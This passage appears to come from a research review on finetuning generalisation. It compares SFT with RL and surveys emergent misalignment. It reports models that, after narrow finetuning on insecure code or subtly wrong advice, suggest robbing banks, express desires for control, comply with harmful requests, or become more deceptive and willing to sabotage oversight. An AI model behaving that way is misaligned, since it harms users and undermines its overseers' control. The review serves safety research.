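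| Training | Original | Numbers for moves | Random symbols for moves | 10×10 grid | Two boxes | 10×10 grid, two boxes | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% | 93% |
| With varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 84% | 53% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| With worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 53% | 57% | 28% | 3% |
| With both | 100% | 98% | 100% | 74% | 58% | 40% | 0% |
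| RL | 90% | 69% | 55% | 34% | 36% | 10% | 0% |

The second gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in General Points.

| Training | Original | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 68% |
| With varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| With worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% | 0% |
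| With both | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% | 0% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% | 0% |

Training on varied prompts fixed the model's failure to follow new labels in Sokoban but slightly reduced its performance on the original version. As in the string-rewriting experiments, the model learned to read the instructions when they varied. The hypothesis doesn't fit every case. In General Points, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23% when face cards counted as 5 and 1% in the fake version, so it wasn't simply applying the old rule.

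Lin and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. Chu and colleagues tested with face cards counting as 11, 12 and 13, and on that rule varied prompts raised Llama's score only from 0% to 6%. The model had to read a new instruction and also calculate with values above 10, which had not appeared in its training. Worked reasoning raised the score to 86%.

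Keeping the model close to its starting point also helped in some runs. Earlier studies had found that RL changes a model less than SFT does, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. In Sokoban, the strongest penalty raised Llama's score on random symbols from 0% to 77%, but lowered its score on the original version from 92% to 78%. The same penalty barely helped Qwen on new labels.

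### Worked reasoning and harder problems

Varied prompts on their own did not help with harder problems. In Sokoban, they lowered scores on larger grids, and in General Points, scores for larger numbers and five cards stayed near zero. Worked reasoning did help, most clearly in General Points with larger numbers, where success rose from 2% to 80%. In Sokoban, it helped with two boxes but not when only the grid was larger. Adding varied prompts to the reasoning raised the larger-grid score from 53% to 74%, so prompt variety was useful on harder puzzles once the model had learned a method.

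The comparison with RL deserves some caution because Lin and colleagues report each method's checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which inflates all the scores. Llama trained with RL reached only 43% on the original Sokoban, so beating it there proves little, and RL was still ahead on five-card games. The worked reasoning used for SFT came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on each game, so SFT still depended on RL.

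Ren and colleagues tested whether training on worked reasoning transfers between subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on four sets of about 20,000 examples. Two sets had the same mathematics problems, one with long reasoning before the final solution and one without it. The third, NuminaMath, was their set of low-quality solutions. The fourth was Countdown, an arithmetic game with little variety in content.

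| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics without reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

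Finetuning on reasoning about one simple game improved coding and science more than finetuning on varied mathematics problems without reasoning. The model seems to have learned habits that are useful in many subjects, such as checking a step and going back when it fails. Topic variety still mattered, since varied mathematics with reasoning did better than the game on all four tests. The game's advantage also depends on the base model. With InternLM2.5-20B, varied mathematics without reasoning gave a higher science score than the game, 35.7% against 25.3%.

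Ren and colleagues also found that researchers can stop training too early. After one pass through the mathematics data, their models were much better at mathematics, but they had made limited gains in other reasoning and followed instructions less well. These results resembled those of SFT's critics. After eight passes, scores outside mathematics had mostly recovered and risen above the starting level. Smaller, weaker models gained little from the same data and mainly wrote longer answers.

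### Whose solutions to train on, and how many

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that comparisons of RL and SFT have usually given SFT less data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others covering subjects such as science, medicine and planning. The RL run sampled eight attempts at each problem and rewarded correct final answers.

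They compared two sources of written solutions for SFT. One was Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and the other was the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had just trained with RL. For each problem, they kept one correct solution if the source produced any in up to 128 attempts. This gave 15,607 examples from Qwen3-14B and 14,512 from the RL-tuned copy. They also mixed the two sources in five proportions. The mathematics averages below come from their individual scores.

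| Training | Mathematics, average of 5 | Other tasks, average of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 33.8 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 |
| SFT, RL-tuned copy only | 51.3 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-tuned copy and 30% Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 40.1 |
| SFT, half and half | 51.1 | 35.4 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B only | 50.3 | 34.9 |

On the tasks other than mathematics, the stronger model's solutions were the least useful, and the 70/30 mixture was the best SFT set. All the training sets gave similar results in mathematics, so a test restricted to mathematics would not have shown these differences.

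The next experiment varied the amount of data using three datasets. The first had about 10,000 examples, one correct solution for each problem the model had solved at least once during RL. The second had 39,623 examples, the same as the number of correct attempts in the RL run. The third also matched the number of wrong attempts by adding 98,641 solutions with wrong final answers, for a total of about 138,000 examples.

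The set of 10,000 gave better results outside mathematics than the original one of about 15,000, although it was smaller. Hou and colleagues suggest that training on problems beyond the model's reach does harm. RL avoids such problems automatically. In the version they use, attempt i at a problem receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are over all eight attempts. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight succeed, so RL learns only from problems that the model solves some of the time. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, builds on this kind of explanation and filters SFT data to narrow the gap with RL.

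With 39,623 correct solutions, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. With all 138,000 examples, SFT on the RL-tuned copy's solutions averaged 43.7, compared with 43.8 for RL. SFT on a mixture with 10% of the solutions from Qwen3-14B averaged 44.4. More data helped much less when the solutions came from the stronger model, and SFT on those averaged 36.7.

Hou and colleagues take the 44.4 as evidence that SFT can generalise better than RL, but the evidence is weak. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so a gap of 0.6 is roughly one standard error of the difference. They also trained each model only once and picked the best of several mixtures. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5. The best proportion was also different each time, at 70/30 in the small set, 90/10 in the large one and 50/50 with Qwen3-8B-Base. The results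 support the weaker claim that SFT can match RL when it uses an RL-tuned model's solutions.

### Scores below chance

Some of the scores behind these averages are too low to measure reasoning. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question, so a model that knew nothing but always picked an option would score about 10%. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, the model scored 1.1%. The scoring program probably found no usable answer in most responses.

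Several things could cause this. Hou and colleagues' mathematics prompts all ask for the final answer in a box, and a finetuned model might keep using one when a test expects another format. Qwen3-14B's solutions may also have taught the model to write such long responses that the test cut it off before it answered. Counting the responses without a usable answer would help distinguish these explanations from a real loss of ability.

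The effect on the averages is large. Scores on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the same exam, collapse in the same way. The last column below averages the ten tasks other than these two exams.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 21.0 | 37.5 |
| RL | 45.7 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, RL-tuned copy only | 19.4 | 13.8 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL-tuned copy and 30% Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 15.1 | 44.5 |
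| SFT, 10% RL-tuned copy and 90% Qwen3-14B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 43.8 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B only | 1.1 | 0.8 | 41.7 |

Without the two exams, RL's lead over the 70/30 mixture shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2, and its lead over SFT on solutions from Qwen3-14B, the stronger model, shrinks from 8.9 to 3.0. Training on a set with 90% of its solutions from Qwen3-14B works slightly better than training on a set with none. Training only on Qwen3-14B's solutions still gives the worst results, but the clear advantage of solutions close to the model's own mostly disappears.

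The same doubt applies to the improvement from more data. With solutions from the RL-tuned copy, the larger set raised the average by 5.0 points. Regaining RL's scores on the two exams would by itself account for 3.7 of those points.

The model scored below chance on MMLU-Pro even before finetuning, so some of RL's gain may also come from learning to answer in a usable form. Three tasks, including MMLU-Pro, account for about four fifths of RL's total gain. On five of the twelve tasks, RL changed the score by a point or less.

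Ren and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a stronger model's mathematics solutions, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 55.2% to 69.5%. The base model, the length of training and the test procedure all differed, but a stronger model's solutions evidently don't have to ruin performance on this exam. Answering in the wrong format is still a failure outside the training distribution, and users would notice it, but fixing it calls for different data, such as prompts that ask for answers in many forms.

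### Coverage of solution methods

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to the variety of methods in the solutions. They had a language model label the methods used in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found 138 in total. They count a method as covered if it appears at least 100 times. The data covered 101 methods with one solution per problem from the RL-tuned copy, and 132 with eight. Part of this increase is due to the size of the dataset alone, because a method that makes up a constant share of the solutions will reach 100 appearances once the set is large enough.

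In a more direct test, the researchers generated extra solutions and kept only those that used the common methods, which make up 80% of all uses. The model trained on these solutions used rare methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro, 40 of them in correct answers. The model trained on unrestricted solutions used rare methods 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. The data therefore influenced which methods the model tried in other subjects. Formatting failures could affect the counts of correct answers here too, so those counts are weaker evidence that rare methods improved the model's reasoning.

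They support the explanation with a theorem about a very small network, with one attention layer and one training step. Each question has K correct answers, one for each method, and pₖ is the share of training answers that use method k. The test prompts are ones that only a single method solves. For large K, the theorem gives three results:

- If pₖ ≥ 1/log K for the methods in the test, the error after SFT is at most of order 1/K³.
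- If pₖ ≤ 1/K for those methods, the network gives the correct answer with probability at most ½ after SFT.
- After RL, the error is at most of order 1/K³ whatever the methods.

SFT teaches common methods more strongly because it copies the frequencies in the data. In this theoretical model, RL rewards every correct answer equally and spreads probability evenly over the methods. Real RL is less thorough because it can reward only the solutions that the language model tries.

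For K = 100, the upper threshold is about 22% and the lower one is 1%. The theorem guarantees nothing for shares in between. Since the shares add up to 100%, the guarantee for SFT can cover at most four of the hundred methods per question. The thresholds apply to shares, and drawing more solutions from the same source doesn't change a method's expected share. The theorem shows how SFT can lose rare methods, but not that coverage caused the improvement in the experiments.

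### When correct, familiar and varied answers differ

Developers often filter finetuning data by whether the final answer is correct. In the largest set that Hou and colleagues used, 71% of the solutions had wrong final answers, yet adding them to the correct solutions improved results outside mathematics. Training for three passes on the correct solutions alone took a similar amount of compute but gave worse results, so extra training steps do not explain the gain.

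Most of these solutions apparently go wrong late or in one place. In a sample, one language model judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of solutions, and another did so in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones lowered the average only from 43.7 to 43.4. In a long mathematics solution, nearly all of the training loss comes from the steps rather than the final answer. Careful reasoning would not make up for an assistant's answer that ends by giving instructions for a break-in, because the final decision is what matters there. NuminaMath shows that poor solutions can do harm in mathematics too.

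Correct solutions can also be unfamiliar to the model being trained. Qwen3-14B's solutions were all correct and came from a model stronger at maths, but training on them alone transferred least. Solutions from the RL-tuned copy consist mostly of tokens to which the original model already gave high probability, so training on them requires smaller updates and probably preserves more of the model's existing abilities. But a model's own solutions tend to repeat the methods it uses most. A modest share of solutions from another source adds methods that the model rarely uses, which may be why mixtures did best.

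Finetuning data can score well on correctness and still have unwanted effects. Ren and colleagues checked the final answer of every solution in their mathematics set, which contained no harmful requests. After training on it, the model complied with harmful requests more often. Its reasoning justified complying, for example by concluding that the request was for educational purposes. This increase was much smaller when they trained on the same problems and answers without the long reasoning, which was the part of the data that had helped most with coding and science.

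## Experiments that plant flawed answers

Ren and colleagues found that finetuning on solutions they had checked for correctness increased harmful compliance as a side effect. Other researchers deliberately put a flaw in the answers, then look for misbehaviour on subjects the data didn't cover. They usually also train a control model on good answers.

### Insecure code

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues introduced the term "emergent misalignment" in a preprint. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*. The researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant returns code with a security hole. For example, the code might insert a website visitor's input directly into a database command, which lets an attacker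 run their own commands. The researchers removed all comments from the code and filtered out explicit references to security, so the answers contain no warning.

After this training, the models gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model for programming. Models finetuned on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, did not show the effect.

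The test consisted of eight open-ended questions and 48 more that the researchers registered in advance, to check that the effect did not depend on the original eight. It was weaker on the 48. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, a referee objects that every model except GPT-4o scored around 3% or less on them. Betley and colleagues answered that the exact rate depends on the model and the questions, and that their aim was to show that the effect exists. They also cited higher rates from *Thought Crime* (Chua and colleagues, 2025), which used newer models and added sets of subtly harmful advice:

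| Model | Insecure code | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 48% | 40% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | not given | 18% | 5% | 14% |

The referees also proposed simpler explanations. They suggested that words such as "exploit" and "kill" in the code might have made the models hostile, but the dataset contains neither word. They also suggested that finetuning might only have removed the models' habit of refusing. Betley and colleagues tested this by comparing the insecure-code models with models finetuned to comply with harmful requests. The two groups behaved very differently, and the insecure-code models produced harmful content even when the user had asked for nothing harmful.

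Finetuning on a dataset that contained no task had the same effect. Its answers were lists of numbers, many with sinister associations. Two control datasets of ordinary numbers produced no emergent misalignment.

### Bad advice in plain text

Models finetuned on code tend to answer other questions with code, which the judge does not count as misaligned, so code is poorly suited to measuring how far a flaw spreads. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) instead finetuned models on three sets of ordinary text: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that models finetuned on these sets had misalignment rates of up to 40%, with coherence scores above 95%. Turner and colleagues tested models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the misalignment rate rose with size in every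 family except Google's Gemma.

The flawed answers in these datasets sound like normal advice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 6,000 financial questions with answers that give recommendations such as putting emergency savings into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions, and for each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o on each kind of answer separately. They used 44 test questions and a stricter judge than Betley and colleagues had, which counted a response as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people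 or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment to a similar degree across all eight fields, and none of the sets of correct answers did. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model finetuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because the obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish and led to more absurd responses, which the judge counted as incoherent.

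A model can become misaligned without copying flawed answers. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became broadly misaligned in several fields.

Results on cheating are less uniform. A reward hack is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on hacks of harmless tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) lists their result as a replication of emergent misalignment. But when Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main test. It did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, which a test for overt malice would have missed.

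### How much flawed data it takes

In all these datasets, every or nearly every answer is flawed. Real datasets are more likely to contain mostly good answers with some errors. To find how many flawed answers it takes to cause misalignment, Wang and colleagues varied their share while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only when 75% of the examples were flawed, and it was still mild.

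Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o with code, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, with correct answers in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of them. The first test measured skill with 100 questions from the same field as the training data. The second used questions from the earlier work on emergent misalignment, and a judge scored the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (evil). The table shows the results for obvious errors. "Bad" is the share of answers on the first test that the judge called poor or dangerous. For finance and law, this share is calculated from the published counts. "Evil" is the share of responses on the second test that scored 4 or 5.

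| Wrong answers in training | Code: bad | Code: evil | Finance: bad | Finance: evil | Law: bad | Law: evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 0% | 85% | 22.5% | 90% | 29.7% |
| 75% | 29% | 0% | 58% | 9.5% | 41% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Models' skill declined well before their alignment did. When three quarters of the legal answers in the finetuning data were wrong, the model gave bad answers to 41% of legal questions, but only 2.3% of its other responses were evil. A developer who tests only for evil responses could release an assistant that gives dangerous legal advice.

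With subtle errors, the rate of evil responses dropped more steeply as the share of wrong answers fell. When 90% of answers were wrong, subtle errors produced more evil responses than obvious errors did (46.5% in law and 38.9% in finance). At 75% wrong, the rate was zero in law and 5% in finance. The published alignment scores for health are identical to those for finance, which looks like a copying mistake, so only the skill results for health are usable. They follow much the same pattern as those for the other advice fields.

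When 10% of the finetuning data was wrong, between 0% and 3% of the answers in Ouyang and colleagues' table were bad, and 0% were evil. These figures do not support their conclusion that this much wrong data is enough for a dramatic loss of skill and safety. The number of answers that the judge called excellent did fall, for example from 78 to 9 out of 100 legal questions. But the baseline was GPT-4o before any finetuning, as the researchers did not train a model on entirely correct answers. The drop could come from imitating the style of the correct answers, which may have been plainer than GPT-4o's own.

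The two dose experiments also differ on where misalignment starts. Wang and colleagues found it at 25% in health and 75% in code, while Ouyang and colleagues found none at 50% in finance or law and none at 90% in code. Ouyang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, so a model that would otherwise give a malicious answer one time in ten could appear perfectly aligned. This may not fully explain the difference, since Betley and colleagues later tested lower temperatures and found emergent misalignment at all of them, with no clear trend.

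### Adding ordinary chats, and training the flaw away

Correct answers in the same field directly contradict the flawed ones. Ordinary chats on other subjects don't, but they can rule out the broader lesson. For example, normal answers about cooking and history are compatible with "give risky financial advice" but not with "give harmful advice".

*Activation Oracles* (2025) gives some evidence that this works. It trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on each of Turner and colleagues' three datasets together with chat data. Five of the six resulting models showed negligible misalignment on ten test questions. The exception was Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice, at 18% (±8 points). The paper credits the chat data, but Turner and colleagues measured their high rates on different base models, which may explain some of the difference.

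Chat data could also weaken the effect because the model learns the planted flaw less thoroughly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which studies a wider range of narrowly finetuned models, reports that mixing in unrelated data sometimes impaired learning of the intended behaviour. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the flaw in the field where it was planted as well as outside it.

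Finetuning on good answers can also reverse misalignment after it has appeared. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with 6,000 insecure programs and finetuned it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous response. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, even though health is unrelated to the original flaw.

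Retraining on good health advice suppressed the spread of misbehaviour beyond code, but the model still wrote insecure code more often afterwards than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour also remained above their starting level after 180 training steps.

### Task matters more than topic

Most of these experiments vary the topic of the flawed answers, but the user always asks for advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also varied the task. They crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) to get twelve combinations. Each combination has 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, and every prompt comes with a good answer and a misaligned one. They finetuned a model on the misaligned answers from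 one combination, then tested it on all twelve and on 240 prompts covering 29 other domains.

Misalignment spread more evenly across domains than across tasks. For example, a model finetuned on bad medical tutoring also tended to tutor badly in finance and sports, but its critiques were less affected. Transfer was usually strongest when the training and test tasks were the same. Advice and tutoring also transferred strongly to each other, perhaps because in both the assistant can tell the user directly what to do. The main results are for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and results from Llama and OLMo models support them.

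This fits the small differences between domains in earlier work. Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment after bad advice in all eight fields they tested. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports misalignment rates of 34.5% for its finance model, 27.3% for its sports model and 26.8% for its medical model. A further test used 50 pairs of a misaligned and an aligned response, with the misaligned ones written by the medical model. Finetuning raised the probability of the misaligned response relative to the aligned one for all 50 pairs in the finance model and for 49 in the sports model. Training on bad financial or sports advice had therefore moved the models towards the same bad answers as training on bad medical advice. The legal advice in *Thought Crime* is a partial exception, since it led to less than a third of the misalignment rate that medical advice did in Qwen3-32B.

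Misalignment rates in the grid are much higher than those from open-ended questions. Askin and colleagues built four misaligned Llama-3.1-8B models from the grid's cells, and these averaged 83.3%, compared with 6.7% before finetuning. Their judge scores whether a response is safe, truthful and helpful, so a badly misleading summary can count as misaligned even if it shows no malice. Some of the misalignment that spreads across the grid may therefore be a habit of answering badly.

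Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for harm. An answer to a question about a risky investment can easily be plausible but ruinous, whereas a summary of a page of mathematics hardly can. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate each prompt's potential for harmful answers without seeing any responses, and prompts with higher ratings had higher misalignment rates after finetuning. So a difference in misalignment rates between two test tasks can reflect the prompts as well as what the model learned.

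### A synthetic world with the same grid

To remove this complication, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which every prompt allows both a "good" and a "bad" answer. Its basic unit is a step, which represents one idea in a text, such as a symptom in a medical question. Each step has its own small grammar that can produce many different strings of tokens, just as people can phrase one idea in many ways. The model receives only these strings.

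A domain is a set of steps with rules about which can follow which. To write a prompt, the program walks at random through these steps, for example 4, 25 and 46, and puts a task label in front. Each task has two variants, which use different rules to choose the steps that form the answer. In one task, variant 1 gives the last step, so the answer here would be a new phrasing of step 46, and variant 2 gives the first, step 4. The researchers call variant 1 aligned and variant 2 misaligned, though neither is better in itself.

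They trained a small model, of the size of GPT-2-small, in three stages:

1. They pretrained it on data from every combination of domain and task.
2. They finetuned it to use variant 1 everywhere.
3. They finetuned it on variant 2 in a single combination of domain and task.

They then measured how much more often the model used variant 2 elsewhere. In the larger of their two worlds, which had 10 domains and 12 tasks, they could also set how similar any two domains or tasks were. Variant 2 spread widely to other domains when the task stayed the same, but much less when the task changed, even between similar domains.

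The artificial language confirms that task can matter more than domain even without uneven prompts. But it can't reproduce a general idea of harm, because nothing makes variant 2 harmful. In natural language, a model may have learned during pretraining what bad advice and misleading summaries have in common, which could make misalignment spread more easily across tasks.

In the smaller world, with 5 domains and 6 tasks, misalignment spread further across domains for tasks that the model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task relies on the same computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in all of them. With only six tasks, the trend is only suggestive. For a hard task, raising the share of variant 2 in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled its spread to other domains, from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, the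 spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

Realignment followed a different pattern. In the natural-language grid, the researchers took each misaligned model and finetuned it on good answers from each cell in turn. Most cells reduced misalignment on the 240 broader prompts to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it, so Wang and colleagues' success in repairing a model with health advice was not specific to the pair of tasks they used. Realignment may have differed because these models had already gone through extensive safety training, and a few good answers only had to restore their earlier behaviour. If so, the ease of realignment is weak evidence of how far the effect of good answers would spread in a model that had never learned to behave well.

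### Economics answers that shift a model's politics

A developer could in principle find and remove insecure code or bad medical advice, but the economics data of Graham and colleagues would pass most checks. They wrote 200 economics questions and two sets of answers in dry academic prose, one with arguments for free markets and low public spending and the other with left-leaning arguments. The answers are factually defensible and passed the moderation filter of OpenAI's finetuning service. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on each set and then asked the resulting models about topics such as criminal justice, the environment, holidays and food.

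A judge scored the political leaning of each response. For a prompt p and a topic category k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = (average score after finetuning) − (average score before finetuning).

Breadth is the range of categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification is the difference between the shift from finetuning and the shift from few-shot prompting. For few-shot prompting, the researchers put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt and measured its shift on the same questions.

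Most categories moved in the political direction of the finetuning data. The average shift across domains was −0.19 with the right-leaning data and +0.17 with the left-leaning data, where negative numbers mean a move to the right. Neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. On economics itself, prompting with five examples reproduced most of the shift, but in other domains finetuning usually produced a much larger one. Prompting was still a useful way to preview the direction of the shift with little compute.

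Eight of the questions asked only what the model thought about a group of people. The model finetuned on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers in 28% of samples, while the original model gave none. A model finetuned on 100 questions about music, answered in the voice of a conservative country-music fan, gave them in 51%.

The shift is not purely ideological, though. On questions that pushed towards hard-left views, the right-leaning economics model's extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.31, about as high as its score on hard-right questions (0.28). Finetuning apparently also made the model more willing to go along with whatever the question suggested. Models trained on balanced economics answers were also somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so part of the rightward shift came from the subject or from finetuning itself.

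Other checks gave smaller effects. On OpinionsQA, an opinion survey scored without a judge, right-leaning training moved the partisan score from +0.05 to +0.01, and left-leaning training moved it to +0.07. In Gemma-3 12B, the average shifts were −0.04 after right-leaning training and +0.09 after left-leaning training. The direction was the same each time, but the size depended heavily on the model and the measure.

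Graham and colleagues also built datasets closer to what a company might use. Finetuning on 62 questions about business and finance, such as pricing and revenue forecasts, produced about three quarters of the shift seen with the original economics data. Finetuning on 50 answers about workplace policy, written from the affected employee's point of view, produced 90% of the left-leaning shift.

Tone alone could affect a model's behavior. The researchers rewrote the answers to 100 food-safety questions in the style of a wellness magazine but kept the content accurate. The resulting model was less likely to correct users' dangerous delusions (its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58). Fact-checking the training answers would not have caught this. The evidence for a broad effect is weaker here, because the model also shifted by 0.27 on the neutral control questions. Some of the change may be a wellness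 style that the judge detected in all kinds of answers.

Mixing in ordinary assistant data only partly reduced the political shifts. When it made up half of the finetuning data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly in all ten political categories, while the right-leaning model differed significantly in only two.

### Why a narrow flaw might spread

Each narrow dataset fits both a narrow rule and a broad one, so the data alone cannot explain why models so often learn the broad one. A common proposal is that pretraining has already taught the model many kinds of character, including villains and people who give bad advice. On this view, making such a character more prominent raises the probability of every flawed answer in the dataset. To confine the change to one field, the model would also have to learn not to act like that character elsewhere,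 and training on the dataset does not reward that. Soligo and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Askin and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that harmful finetuning shifts a model towards general misalignment more easily than towards misbehaviour in one domain.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity increased most after finetuning on wrong answers. They then tested the effect of each feature by strengthening it in the original model and weakening it in the misaligned ones.

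Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or to descriptions of what not to do. The toxic persona feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was flawed, well below the share at which the tests detected any misalignment.

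Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the idea that the material for a bad character comes from pretraining.

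Experiments in which a feature changes behaviour in both directions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they leave open whether one character explains the whole effect. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched a single feature. For example, models finetuned on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those finetuned on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. In slides on their work, Graham and colleagues say their models seem to take on specific personas that depend on the details of the data. The model trained to appreciate classical music like a snobbish professor became more right-wing on some subjects and more left-wing on the environment.

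The effects in the task grid are uneven, which is also hard to reconcile with a single switch from good to bad character, since that should affect all tasks about equally. Some of the unevenness arises because some prompts leave more room for harm than others. But the effect is strongest when the test task matches the training task, which suggests that models also learn something more specific, such as how to tutor badly.

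*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow finetuning erodes earlier safety training. If that training is weakened but still there, this would explain why misalignment is so easy to reverse. But erosion doesn't easily explain misalignment in models that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated their finetuning on a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. In RL, the versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the standard model, so safety training may offer some protection there. Erosion could still contribute to misalignment in models that have had safety training.

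### From planted flaws to ordinary datasets

Planted datasets are unusually uniform, and this uniformity can itself affect the finetuned model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares models' internal activity on the first few words of unrelated web text before and after finetuning. Adding the average difference back into a model made it write text that resembled the finetuning data. With this difference added, a model finetuned on risky financial advice began to recommend high-growth stocks when asked for a joke. The paper suggests that the traces come from overfitting to an idea that all the training examples share, and mixing in pretraining text mostly removed them. It warns that narrowly finetuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

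The narrowness of these datasets affects some conclusions more than others. A comparison between flawed and correct answers to the same questions remains valid, because both sets are equally narrow. The finding that a fault in one field can appear in another also holds. The measured rates of misalignment are much less transferable, because they come from datasets with few or no good answers to offset the flawed ones. A developer whose data contain 2% bad medical answers among many other tasks cannot infer a misalignment rate from a model finetuned only on bad medical answers.

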